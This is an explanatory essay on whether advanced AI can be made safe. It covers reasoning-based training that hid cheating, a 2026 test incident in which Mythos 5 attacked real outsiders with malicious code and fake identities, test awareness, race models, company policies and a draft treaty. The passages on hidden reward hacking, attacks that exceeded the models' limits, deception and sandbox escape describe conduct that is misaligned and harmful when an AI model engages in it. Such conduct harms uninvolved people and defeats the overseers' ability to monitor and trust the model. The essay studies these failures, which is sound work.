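Many models write out their reasoning before they act. A developer who finds plans to cheat in that reasoning may want to penalise those plans during training. Google has measured the effect of doing so. Its Gemini report, as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes an analysis of a small training run, separate from any model the company sells, in which the model's written reasoning had affected its score.

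The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2 per cent at the start of the run to 36.4 per cent by the end. The model was also cheating more, as features of its solutions that suggest cheating became 26 per cent more common. But words connected with cheating became 61 per cent rarer, so someone who counted them would have thought the model's behaviour had greatly improved.

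If those features track the number of shortcuts, the ones the model didn't mention became roughly four times as common (1.26 × 36.4/11.2), while the ones it mentioned fell by only about a tenth. Google compared this with a similar run in which the scoring no longer had access to the reasoning. In that run, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts about as often as before, so the penalty probably caused the model to leave more of them unmentioned.

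The experiment is small and concerns shortcuts rather than attempts to gain power, but it shows that this kind of training can make a measurement useless. Developers can avoid this mistake by leaving the reasoning out of the scoring, but they also have to notice when they are making it. Cheng adds that Gemini 3.1 Pro is unusually good at controlling what appears in its written reasoning, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures such control did not yet exist.

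Interpretability, the study of a network's internal workings, would give developers evidence that doesn't depend on what a model writes. Christiano thinks Yudkowsky is unreasonably pessimistic about it, though he agrees that the problem looks hard, and in 2022 he said the field had standards it couldn't yet meet. To satisfy the technical condition, its methods would have to reveal whether a model is holding back for a reason that would disappear once it could win, not just where a network stores some concept. An investigation of the most serious test incident of 2026 still relied heavily on what the models wrote.

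### The incident of July 2026

That incident happened during a routine test of hacking skills. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute was comparing two simulated computer networks on which seven models had to find a protected piece of data. In 10 of the 122 runs, a model took actions on the real internet against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such actions in 9 of its 43 runs.

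In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute has found no resulting harm. The misbehaviour took place between 25 and 28 July. A general security alarm revealed it on the 28th, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour.

The circumstances were unusual because the institute had turned on internet access, turned off the filters that normally block dangerous requests, and not told the models to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also implied that no permitted solution existed. But a difficult task and a careless set-up can't fully explain the misbehaviour, because some of it occurred in runs in which Mythos 5 had everything it needed to solve the task properly.

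In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out whether the model had simply misunderstood its situation. In its reasoning, it had often called its human targets simulated characters. The team summarised the record of the run up to just before the attack, in the way the model's software normally does, and added facts to the summary. They then either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it what it thought of its situation.

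After about four added facts, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked, that the attack would hurt a real person and was outside the rules. After 16, it still attacked in every run. When the team also added a section telling it outright not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Developers would normally put such an instruction in the prompt, where a model might be more likely to follow it. Of the seven models in this experiment, only Anthropic's newer Opus 5.5 did not frequently attack in situations where it answered that doing so would harm real people.

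The team calls this motivated reasoning. They listed 15 kinds of plainly bad argument about whether the target was real, and every kind that a model used favoured the conclusion that it was simulated. In one, Mythos 5 treated signs that the maintainer used AI tools as evidence that the maintainer was an AI. Limited intelligence is a poor explanation, because less capable Anthropic models made bad arguments less often. Training that rewards finishing the task might explain it, but the team lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

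These replays are strong evidence that alignment failed in the institute's sense of the word, because Mythos 5 could state the limits and broke them anyway. They also show that interviewing a model is a poor test, since its answers did not predict its actions. As far as anyone can tell, Mythos 5 was trying to finish the task, and the replays don't show that it was seeking power. A much more capable system that broke limits to finish its task could still be very dangerous if controlling more of the world would help it finish.

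### Better behaviour or better recognition

Järviniemi and colleagues tested how common the problem was by placing eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each beginning with a record of failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason the models gave when they held back.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
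|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the rules or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, at the bottom, both scored zero, but for different reasons. Opus 5.5 usually stopped because it judged the attack to be wrong or out of bounds, while GPT-5.5 usually stopped because it saw no way to carry it out. A more capable model with GPT-5.5's attitude might attack, which may partly explain why the rate rose across OpenAI's models from 0 to 7 and then 32 per cent.

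The trend among Anthropic's models after Mythos 5 looks much better, but those models also suspected far more often that they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility that it was in an alignment test in only 2 per cent of runs. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute it to better alignment.

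A rough calculation suggests that test awareness is unlikely to explain the whole improvement. Suppose Mythos 5.1 would attack as often as Mythos 5 whenever it did not recognise a test, and never when it did. To bring the rate down from 60 to 0.3 per cent, it would have to recognise the test in 99.5 per cent of runs. That is possible, particularly if models can recognise a test without writing anything about it, but it is a strong assumption. Some of the improvement is probably real, but how much is unknown, and that amount is what matters for the critical try.

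GPT-6 Astra presents the opposite difficulty, because its 32 per cent attack rate may overstate how often it would attack real people. In 89 per cent of runs, its output correctly described its tool results as fabricated. The result still counts against its alignment, since it went outside its instructions, but it can't be used to estimate a real-world rate. The 100 scenarios show that researchers can measure misbehaviour in models that don't recognise the test, but have no reliable way to measure it in models that do.

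Other companies also had incidents that summer. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people were lumping together quite different failures. OpenAI's agents had found a way out of containment, earlier tests by Anthropic and Meta had an accidental internet connection, and the UK institute had connected its models on purpose. In all of these cases, he said, nobody was monitoring the tests.

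Anthropic's search for incidents shows how hard it is to find failures after the fact. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes an initial scan of about 141,000 records, which found three cases in which the company's models had broken into real systems after being told they were in a simulation. The scan missed a set of records containing a fourth case, from January, which came to light only in August. A much wider scan of about 481 million records then found no others as serious, which is reassuring about how often such incidents happen. But the oldest of the four went unnoticed for about seven months, and after a critical try nobody would have that long to find a failure.

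### What passing would look like

Testing alone can't meet the technical condition, however many tests a developer runs. If a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of situations, the chance that it behaves well in *n* independent tests is (1 − *r*)^*n*, which falls to 5 per cent when *n* is about 3/*r*. A hundred clean tests therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. Transformer reports that Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher, has said companies would have to make their systems "millions of times safer" to match what people accept from nuclear reactors. Ruling out a failure rate of one in a million takes about three million clean tests, and none of them counts if the model detects that it is being tested. Even three million clean tests would mostly sample ordinary situations, rather than rare ones such as an opportunity to take over the world.

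Developers therefore need to measure how often a system behaves well and also give an argument for why it does. Anthropic's 2025 report relied partly on the claims that its models were weak at deception on complex tasks and that they had no consistent dangerous goals. Anthropic acknowledged that it lacked high confidence in its measurements of some of these abilities. A system able to take over is by definition not weak in the relevant ways, so the first claim will no longer be available and the case for safety will depend entirely on the system's goals.

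A convincing case that an AI system's goals are safe would need several results that nobody has yet shown for the most capable models. Developers would predict, before training each new generation of models, how often and in what circumstances it would break its limits, and their predictions would hold up over several generations. One team would plant hidden faults in models, including faults that appear only when a model believes it can win, and other teams would find nearly all of them without being told what to look for. Models would behave the same way whether or not they thought they were being tested. Researchers using interpretability tools would find the same goals that the models' behaviour suggested. Outside experts who expected the system to be misaligned would examine all this evidence and find no flaw in it.

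Developers would also need the case ready before the critical try. Because adding computers might be enough to reach that point, they would have to establish in advance how many copies of a model their evidence covers, and repeat the work before running more. If AI systems did much of the research, people would need to check it beforehand or have it checked by systems unlikely to share the same faults.

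None of this looks impossible, and the experiments of 2025 and 2026 are early attempts at parts of it. Greenblatt thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and has written that it could fall to 7 per cent with international coordination and heavy investment in safety. But developers have not agreed on what would count as success. In the autumn of 2026, Cheng pointed out that Anthropic's public roadmap for some of its highest-priority safety goals contained no goal for alignment.

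## Whether developers can afford to stop

Using a safety method takes time because engineers have to run tests, fix what fails and test again. Meanwhile, a rival may keep building. Humanity could therefore know how to align a superintelligence and still die because someone deployed one before finishing this work.

Rushing could be disastrous even if alignment were easy. Some AI researchers compare its possible difficulty with that of past achievements, and put the steam engine near the easy end. Thomas Savery patented a steam pump in 1698 and eventually gave up trying to improve it. In 1769 Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam vehicle without brakes, which pumps had not needed, and he is said to have driven it into a wall. Later inventors could learn from both. Suppose a superintelligence also lacks only the equivalent of brakes, and a few more months of testing would reveal this. A developer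 who skips those months because they fear a competitor or want power would not get a second attempt.

### A race between two teams

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) worked out how much safety competing developers would give up. In their model, *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

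Every team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the others. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. *µ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *µ* is 1, the weakest possible team can match the strongest by dropping every precaution while the strongest keeps all of its own. If *µ* is 10, dropping precautions makes little difference to who wins.

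For example, two teams with *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1 might both start with a safety level of 0.8, with neither knowing its own capability or its rival's. If one team lowers its level by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by about 0.01. A win is worth 0.8 to it, the probability that its AI works, so it gains 0.008. It also loses 0.005, because it would have won half the time anyway and its AI is now slightly more likely to fail. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team lowers its level, and its rival does the same. They stop at 0.5, where a further cut would gain 0.005 and lose 0.005. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither team can do better by changing only its own level, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent.

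Neither team benefits from the cuts. Each still wins half the time, as it would have if both had kept total safety, but its chance of getting a working AI of its own has fallen from 50 to 25 per cent.

### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, the equilibrium level of safety for any number of teams is *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses a safety level of *c*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again up to 1, so weaker teams take more risks. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by *e*. The table gives the resulting chance of disaster.

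| Teams | *µ* | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Extra teams usually make a disaster more likely, and more enmity between teams always does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest reducing enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging projects; merging also reduces the number of teams. Extra teams lower the risk only when each team knows just its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *µ* = 10 and *e* = 1, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five, because only weak teams take risks in this case and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

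Knowledge raises the risk in every row, a result the paper describes as surprising. A team that knows it is weak can win only by skipping precautions, and a leader who sees a rival close behind has to skip them to stay in front. But the model covers only knowledge about capability, and assumes that every team already judges its own chance of disaster correctly. If some teams underestimate the danger, they will skip more precautions than the others and so win more often than their skill alone would allow. Better knowledge of the danger could therefore make the race safer.

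The model also omits the choice not to build, and it ends when the first AI arrives. In reality, even if the winner's system were safe, the runner-up might deploy an unsafe one a few months later.

### Spending a lead

A lead is the time by which one developer is ahead of its nearest rival, and the developer can use that time to work on safety without being overtaken. In the race model, suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, and everyone knows this. If *e*, the hostility between the teams, is 1, the leader can stay ahead with a safety level of only 0.3, which means a 70 per cent chance of disaster. If *e* is 0.5, it can stay ahead with a safety level of 0.6, because a less hostile rival won't take such large risks to avoid coming second.

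Now suppose that a developer has a six-month lead and needs nine months for its safety work. In this invented example, a system deployed with no safety work has a 40 per cent chance of causing disaster. Each month of work lowers that chance by four percentage points, which leaves 4 per cent after nine months. The rival plans to do no safety work and to deploy in six months.

| What the leader does | First to deploy | Chance of disaster |
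|---|---|---|
| Deploys at once | Leader | 40% |
| Works until the lead runs out, then deploys | Leader | 16% |
| Does all nine months of work alone | Rival | 40% |
| Gives the rival its first six months of results | Rival | 16% if the rival uses them all |
| Does the nine months of work in six, with more staff and computers | Leader | 4% |
| Persuades the rival to wait three more months | Leader | 4% |

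If the last two options are unavailable, stopping after six months looks best. But this assumes that every month of work helps equally. If the fault that matters would turn up only in the final round of tests, six months of work would leave the risk at 40 per cent, and only finishing would reduce it.

Developers also don't know exactly how long their lead is. Suppose it is equally likely to be three months or slightly more than nine. Deploying just before three months gives a 28 per cent chance of disaster. Deploying after six months gives the same chance, because half the time the rival has already deployed. Deploying after nine months gives 22 per cent. A developer who deploys at six months because that is the average lead would therefore do worse than one who took nine months to finish the work and accepted an even chance of being overtaken.

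Faster research can shorten the time the leader has for safety work. If AI doubles every developer's pace, a rival six months behind needs only three months to reach the leader's current position. If safety work still takes nine months, the leader can do only a third of it in that time, and the chance of disaster when the lead runs out rises from 16 to 28 per cent.

### Should careful developers race?

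Anthropic makes the best-known case that a careful company should not stop alone. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for dangerous AI, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic replaced this stricter approach in February 2026. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, the company argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

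Whether a careful company reduces the risk of disaster by joining the race depends on how its rivals respond. Suppose that a careless company with no serious competitor would deploy a system with a 40 per cent chance of causing disaster. A careful company then enters the race, with an even chance of deploying first and a system that has a 20 per cent chance of causing disaster. If the risk from the careless company's system stays at 40 per cent, the overall risk falls to 30 per cent. If competition makes the careless company hurry and the risk from its system rises above 60 per cent, the overall risk is higher than the original 40 per cent.

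The careful company also has to stay careful while racing, and outsiders can't easily check that. Leaders of several companies may each believe theirs is the careful one, and they would then all join the race for the same reason. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, see the same danger of a race to the bottom on safety between the United States and China.

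We can also use the race model to test the claim that stopping alone would make the world less safe. Armstrong and colleagues don't consider a team that binds itself in advance, but their model is easy to extend to one. Take the two-team example above, in which neither team knows any capabilities, and let one team irrevocably promise total safety. If the other team chooses a safety level *s*, it wins with probability 1 − *s*²/2. Its expected payoff is *s*(1 − *s*²/2), which is highest when *s* is about 0.82. The second team can be much safer because it no longer has to keep up with a rival's cuts to safety. The chance of disaster falls from 50 to about 12 per cent. The team that made the promise also does better, since its chance of building a working AI rises from 25 to 33 per cent.

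With three teams, the promise is much worse for the team that makes it, whose chance of building a working AI drops from 11 to 4 per cent. The other two still race each other, at a safety level of about 0.48, and the chance of disaster falls only from 67 to 50 per cent. Restraint by one team therefore makes the world safer with either two or three teams, but a team with more than one close rival nearly drops out of the race.

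These results give more support to Anthropic's claim about the loss to a careful developer than to its claim about the danger to the world. But the model leaves out things that matter to Anthropic's case. It assumes that all teams are equally wise, whereas Anthropic fears that the most reckless would win. It also leaves out rivals that take no precautions whatever others do, and so would not respond to a promise, and the benefits of safety research that everyone can use.

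A promise changes a rival's behaviour only if the rival believes it, and Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause before having to keep it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz treats the change as a question of trust. Holden Karnofsky, who argued for the new policy inside Anthropic, thinks making such specific commitments was a mistake. Either way, rivals now have good reason to doubt any voluntary promise that a company's board can rewrite.

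The argument for racing is strongest when the careful developer intends to use its lead to pause. A company that uses its whole lead to build even more capable systems gains no safety from being ahead. A developer could show that it intends to pause by announcing in advance how large a lead would be enough, what dangers would trigger a delay, and who outside the company could confirm that both conditions had been met.

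### An organisation fit to do it

In 2017 Yudkowsky wrote down what an organisation would need before anyone should trust it to build AI of general human-level ability. He thought that no existing project came close. Yudkowsky (2022), in *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, lists six requirements:

- Trustworthy command: the people with legal and practical control over the project, including any running AI, deserve trust.
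- Research closure: the organisation can keep its discoveries within a trusted group, and does so by default.
- Strong operational security: foreign intelligence services and other thieves can't steal the code, or enough information to recreate it within about a year.
- Commitment to the common good: the leaders and staff would credibly use the AI for everyone's benefit.
- Alignment mindset: someone with technical control can foresee new ways for alignment to fail, and everyone expects the work to be very hard and very dangerous.
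- Sufficient resources: the project can compete at the frontier and build a lead of at least a year over less cautious rivals.

Anthropic has published enough about itself to allow a rough assessment. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of applying the policy, decide whether each risk assessment is good enough. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on rivals being dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is supposed to keep the company to its public mission, must also approve. But in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a reading of the company's share prospectus, Mowshowitz (2026) finds that the founders keep control through a special share and, together with the employees, can overrule the trust. In practice, everyone else therefore has to trust the founders.

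Anthropic falls short of the security standard it recommends. It advises the whole industry to aim for roughly the fourth of the security levels defined by the research organisation RAND once AI can automate research, so that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to steal a model. But it doesn't promise to do so if other developers don't. Its own plan is to fund ambitious security research projects, which might or might not bring it to that level.

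The evidence on Anthropic's mindset is mixed. In its policy, Anthropic warns that AI systems may come to do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers should then suspect that the evidence has been manipulated. But Mowshowitz finds a different tone in the company's prospectus, which mentions existential risk only briefly and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Anthropic also tells investors in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals unless it "closes the loop" of recursive self-improvement. It therefore has a strong commercial reason to do the most dangerous kind of research quickly, whatever its commitment to the common good.

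Anthropic could probably afford to stop training new models for several months while it continued selling its existing ones. According to Mowshowitz, it has about 131 billion dollars in hand and had a positive cash flow of 3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. A stop lasting years would be harder to afford, because Anthropic has committed about 800 billion dollars to computing power and needs rapid growth to pay for it. It also appears to lack a year's lead that it could give up, since it expects to lose to competitors unless it automates its own research.

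Yudkowsky's requirements also conflict with each other in practice. The more tightly an organisation guards its research, the harder it is for outsiders to tell whether its leaders deserve trust. The most detailed outside investigation of an AI company so far ran into this difficulty.

### Research at twice the speed

METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI, spent eleven weeks in the autumn of 2026 estimating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and examined the company's internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It accepted no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models.

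METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The main published evidence is an index combining many test scores, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to AI.

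Readers can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could help other developers go faster. That is a reasonable motive in a race, and Yudkowsky's research closure also requires withholding such information. But it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement, because the published evidence alone would support a figure anywhere from slightly above 1 to nearly 3. That evidence also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers, so progress on messier work may have been slower.

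Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a doubling of overall progress implies a much larger effect on researchers. In an example from Anthropic's policy, a developer normally triples both its computing power and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, a ninefold gain. Two years of such progress in one would be an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to become 27 times as efficient, which is three normal years of improvement. Researchers also need computing power to run experiments, and that hasn't grown to match. In a simple model where labour and computing power matter equally, three times as much algorithmic progress takes nine times as much labour.

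Cotra's own range is four to nine, rising to perhaps ten as the easier ideas run out. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that its internal models make them about twelve times as productive. METR itself has found that answers to this kind of survey are unreliable, so the agreement between the two figures is only mild support. Still, if they are anywhere near right, a developer that paused for a month would lose as much work as its researchers used to do in most of a year. Each month of safety work would then put a company much further behind its rivals, just when it most needs those months.

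METR has also reviewed how Anthropic judges its own position. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about the dangers of automated research, partly because it relied on a weak staff survey. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up progress by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version of the August report added that the true figure might plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that Anthropic might already have crossed its own warning threshold.

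### What Anthropic's threshold requires

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic announced in an amendment to its prospectus that it had met this threshold. An earlier draft had said that the company might "imminently" meet it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found no announcement apart from the amendment.

Anthropic meets the threshold if its models can replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also meets the threshold if it observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at twice the rate they would without significant help from AI, as long as the automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. The company said that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed in current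 ones. In its documentation for Mythos 5.2, dated one day earlier, it said that this model had probably not met the threshold by itself.

Acting on expectations makes sense because the research behind faster progress is already finished by the time the progress appears in test scores. Anthropic acknowledged in the prospectus that it had previously failed to notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. But a forecast is harder to check than a measurement, and Zinner points out that the company has not said which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects, or when.

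Meeting the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to pause. Its policy commits it to the following work:

- complete ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers;
- record all critical AI development, and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or AI systems;
- assess the alignment of its models systematically, with the help of interpretability and of teams that try to fool its tests;
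- find more ways round its safeguards than the outside hackers whom it pays to look for them;
- publish risk reports on all of this, which at least one independent expert reviews.

Anthropic has finished one of these tasks, at least for the safeguards against biological weapons. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company built an automated system for finding ways round its safeguards and marked the goal complete on 6 October, nearly three months early. This will make it harder for terrorists to misuse the company's models, but it does nothing to stop a misaligned model inside the company from sabotaging research.

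Anthropic's industry-wide recommendations for the same threshold are much more demanding. Under them, every frontier developer should make a strong argument that its systems have not acquired dangerous goals in training, or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves, and should show that even its chief executive could not misuse the systems to cause a catastrophe. The evidence for such an argument doesn't yet exist for the most capable models, so a company that strictly followed the recommendations would probably have to stop, at least for a time. Anthropic says that it cannot commit to following them on its own, though it would "strongly consider" pausing if that would make its models safer.

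The outside review may be the most useful part. Whenever a report covers models past the threshold and omits important information, Anthropic has to give a nearly complete version to an independent reviewer, who can publish criticism of anything that isn't confidential. At least 200 employees also see the full report. Neither the reviewer nor the employees can order a delay, but they would make it harder to hide that one is needed.

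### Other developers, and the times they held back

The published frameworks of Anthropic's main rivals broadly resemble its policy, but they differ in important ways. OpenAI's promise to stop is firmer than Anthropic's but applies to a more distant danger. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the most serious level of AI self-improvement begins when the company develops a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and keeps up that pace for several months. OpenAI said it would then halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. If its research had sped up about as much as METR thinks Anthropic's has, OpenAI would still be well short of that level.

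OpenAI also reserved the right to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable protections. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it would not add much to the overall risk. Google DeepMind warned in the 2025 version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* that its adoption of the measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. All three companies have therefore allowed themselves to do less if the others don't comply. A developer that wants to stop can't rely on these documents to restrain its rivals, because each rival may be waiting for someone else to go first.

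Developers have nevertheless held back several times. In February 2019, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but withheld the full version for fear of misuse. It released larger versions in stages and published the full one in November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. By then two graduate students had built their own copy, so the delay kept such a model out of other hands for less than nine months. The delay cost OpenAI little, since the model was not yet a valuable product.

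A delay in 2022 was more expensive. Anthropic had a capable chatbot, Claude, by that summer but held it back, partly to test it further and partly to avoid starting a race. OpenAI started the race anyway by releasing ChatGPT that November. Anthropic released Claude the following March, after ChatGPT had made OpenAI famous. By waiting, Anthropic gave up a lead of some months and lost the market to OpenAI.

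OpenAI's pause after the sandbox escape of September 2026 is closer to what survival would require than the other two delays, because it interrupted development and not just release, and because the company was competing hard at the time. But a visible escape gives managers an obvious reason to stop and an obvious fault to repair. Stopping over an incomplete safety case would be much harder, when nothing had yet gone wrong and nobody could say how many months the remaining work would take.

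That September, Brinsa recounts, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down and named AI's growing role in building its successors as his first concern. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic offered in the prospectus a month later to admit outside evaluators unilaterally, but said that its competitors would have to be included in any slowdown at the frontier. Judging by the sums above, Anthropic could probably afford to pause for a few months on its own. If it had to pause until work of unknown length was finished, its rivals would need to stop too, and some of them are in other countries.

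## Whether countries can coordinate and check one another

Only governments can make foreign developers stop. They would have to agree on what to stop, and each would need a way to verify that the others were complying. Most treaties can survive some cheating, but a single secret project that reached superintelligence might leave nobody able to respond.

### Three ways to fail

Nearly every plan for surviving superintelligence fails, Amadori argued in *The Three Filters* in July 2026, because it deals with one danger and leaves two others in place. Amadori works for ControlAI, an organisation that promotes international coordination on AI. The essay describes three "filters" that a civilisation has to get through:

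- War between nuclear powers. A superpower that expects to lose the race may see its rival's victory as its own end. It would start with spying and sabotage. If the rival's project was too well defended, it might attack the electricity grid, support a coup or invade, and any of these could escalate to nuclear war.
- Misaligned AI built in haste. Competing developers make AI only as safe as it has to be for people to use it. Engineers will accept a model that cheats if they can usually catch it. That standard offers little protection when AI takes over a new kind of work, such as AI research, where nobody has yet seen the failures that need fixing.
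- A singleton run by whoever wins. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top that no rival can challenge. Even if a careful company solved alignment, its government would probably seize the project, or foreign spies would steal it, and the new owners could then rule everyone else.

Racing to escape the third danger makes the first two worse. Amadori therefore wants the major powers to end the competition by agreeing to stop or slow down and monitoring one another. The public and its leaders would also have to understand what superintelligence could do.

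The essay's claim that all alignment work is capabilities work is too strong. Training on human feedback did make models more useful as well as better behaved, but other methods can improve behaviour without making models more useful. For example, a tool that locates a network's knowledge of bomb-making lets engineers remove that knowledge, but doesn't show them how to add an ability the network lacks.

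The argument about war depends on what governments believe about superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues think that leaders may dismiss it as science fiction, and find it hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over an apparently harmless activity. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and that a visible leap in a rival's AI could make a government willing to take a similar risk. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, so a race would add to the existing danger of war over Taiwan. Governments that don't take superintelligence seriously are unlikely to fight over it or to sign a treaty against it.

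A more serious objection is that a ban would face the same pressures as any other agreement between countries. If superintelligence is worth fighting a war over, it is also worth breaking a treaty for, and whoever built it in secret would be willing to defy the rest of the world.

A government's temptation to cheat on a ban depends on how likely it thinks it is to control what it builds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it values winning with an AI under its control at 1, a disaster at 0 and life under the agreement at 0.7. If it can't be caught, cheating is the better choice when it thinks its AI has more than a 70 per cent chance of staying under control. If it has an even chance of being caught, and values being caught at 0.5, that threshold rises to 90 per cent. A government that expects any superintelligence to kill everyone has no reason to cheat. Greater confidence in alignment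 could therefore make a ban harder to keep, unless verification improved too.

Secret projects also become easier as chips and training methods improve. A ban could still be worthwhile if it lasted long enough for researchers to make superintelligence safe. How long it could last depends on its terms.

### A draft treaty

In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a detailed draft agreement by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Each of its fifteen articles comes with a commentary and historical precedents. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight detailed proposals for AI agreements and finds that many policies recur across them.

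**Members.** The United States and China would lead the coalition and form its first Executive Council, which could later admit other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years. The coalition would therefore try to bring in every country, and only members could buy AI chips. Taiwan could accept inspections without formally joining, as it does with the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

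**Limits on training.** The draft measures training by the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP), because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. It measures computing hardware against Nvidia's H100 chip.

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 operations | Banned |
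| Other training with more than 10^22 operations | Needs approval from US and Chinese inspectors on site, and may use only listed methods |
| Training with fewer than 10^22 operations | Unrestricted |
| Keeping a cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

These limits are strict. By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 that year, would take a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years for 10^24.

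Each country would have 120 days to find its larger chip clusters, move them into declared facilities and register them. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory, which is feasible because few companies can make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that print the finest circuits.

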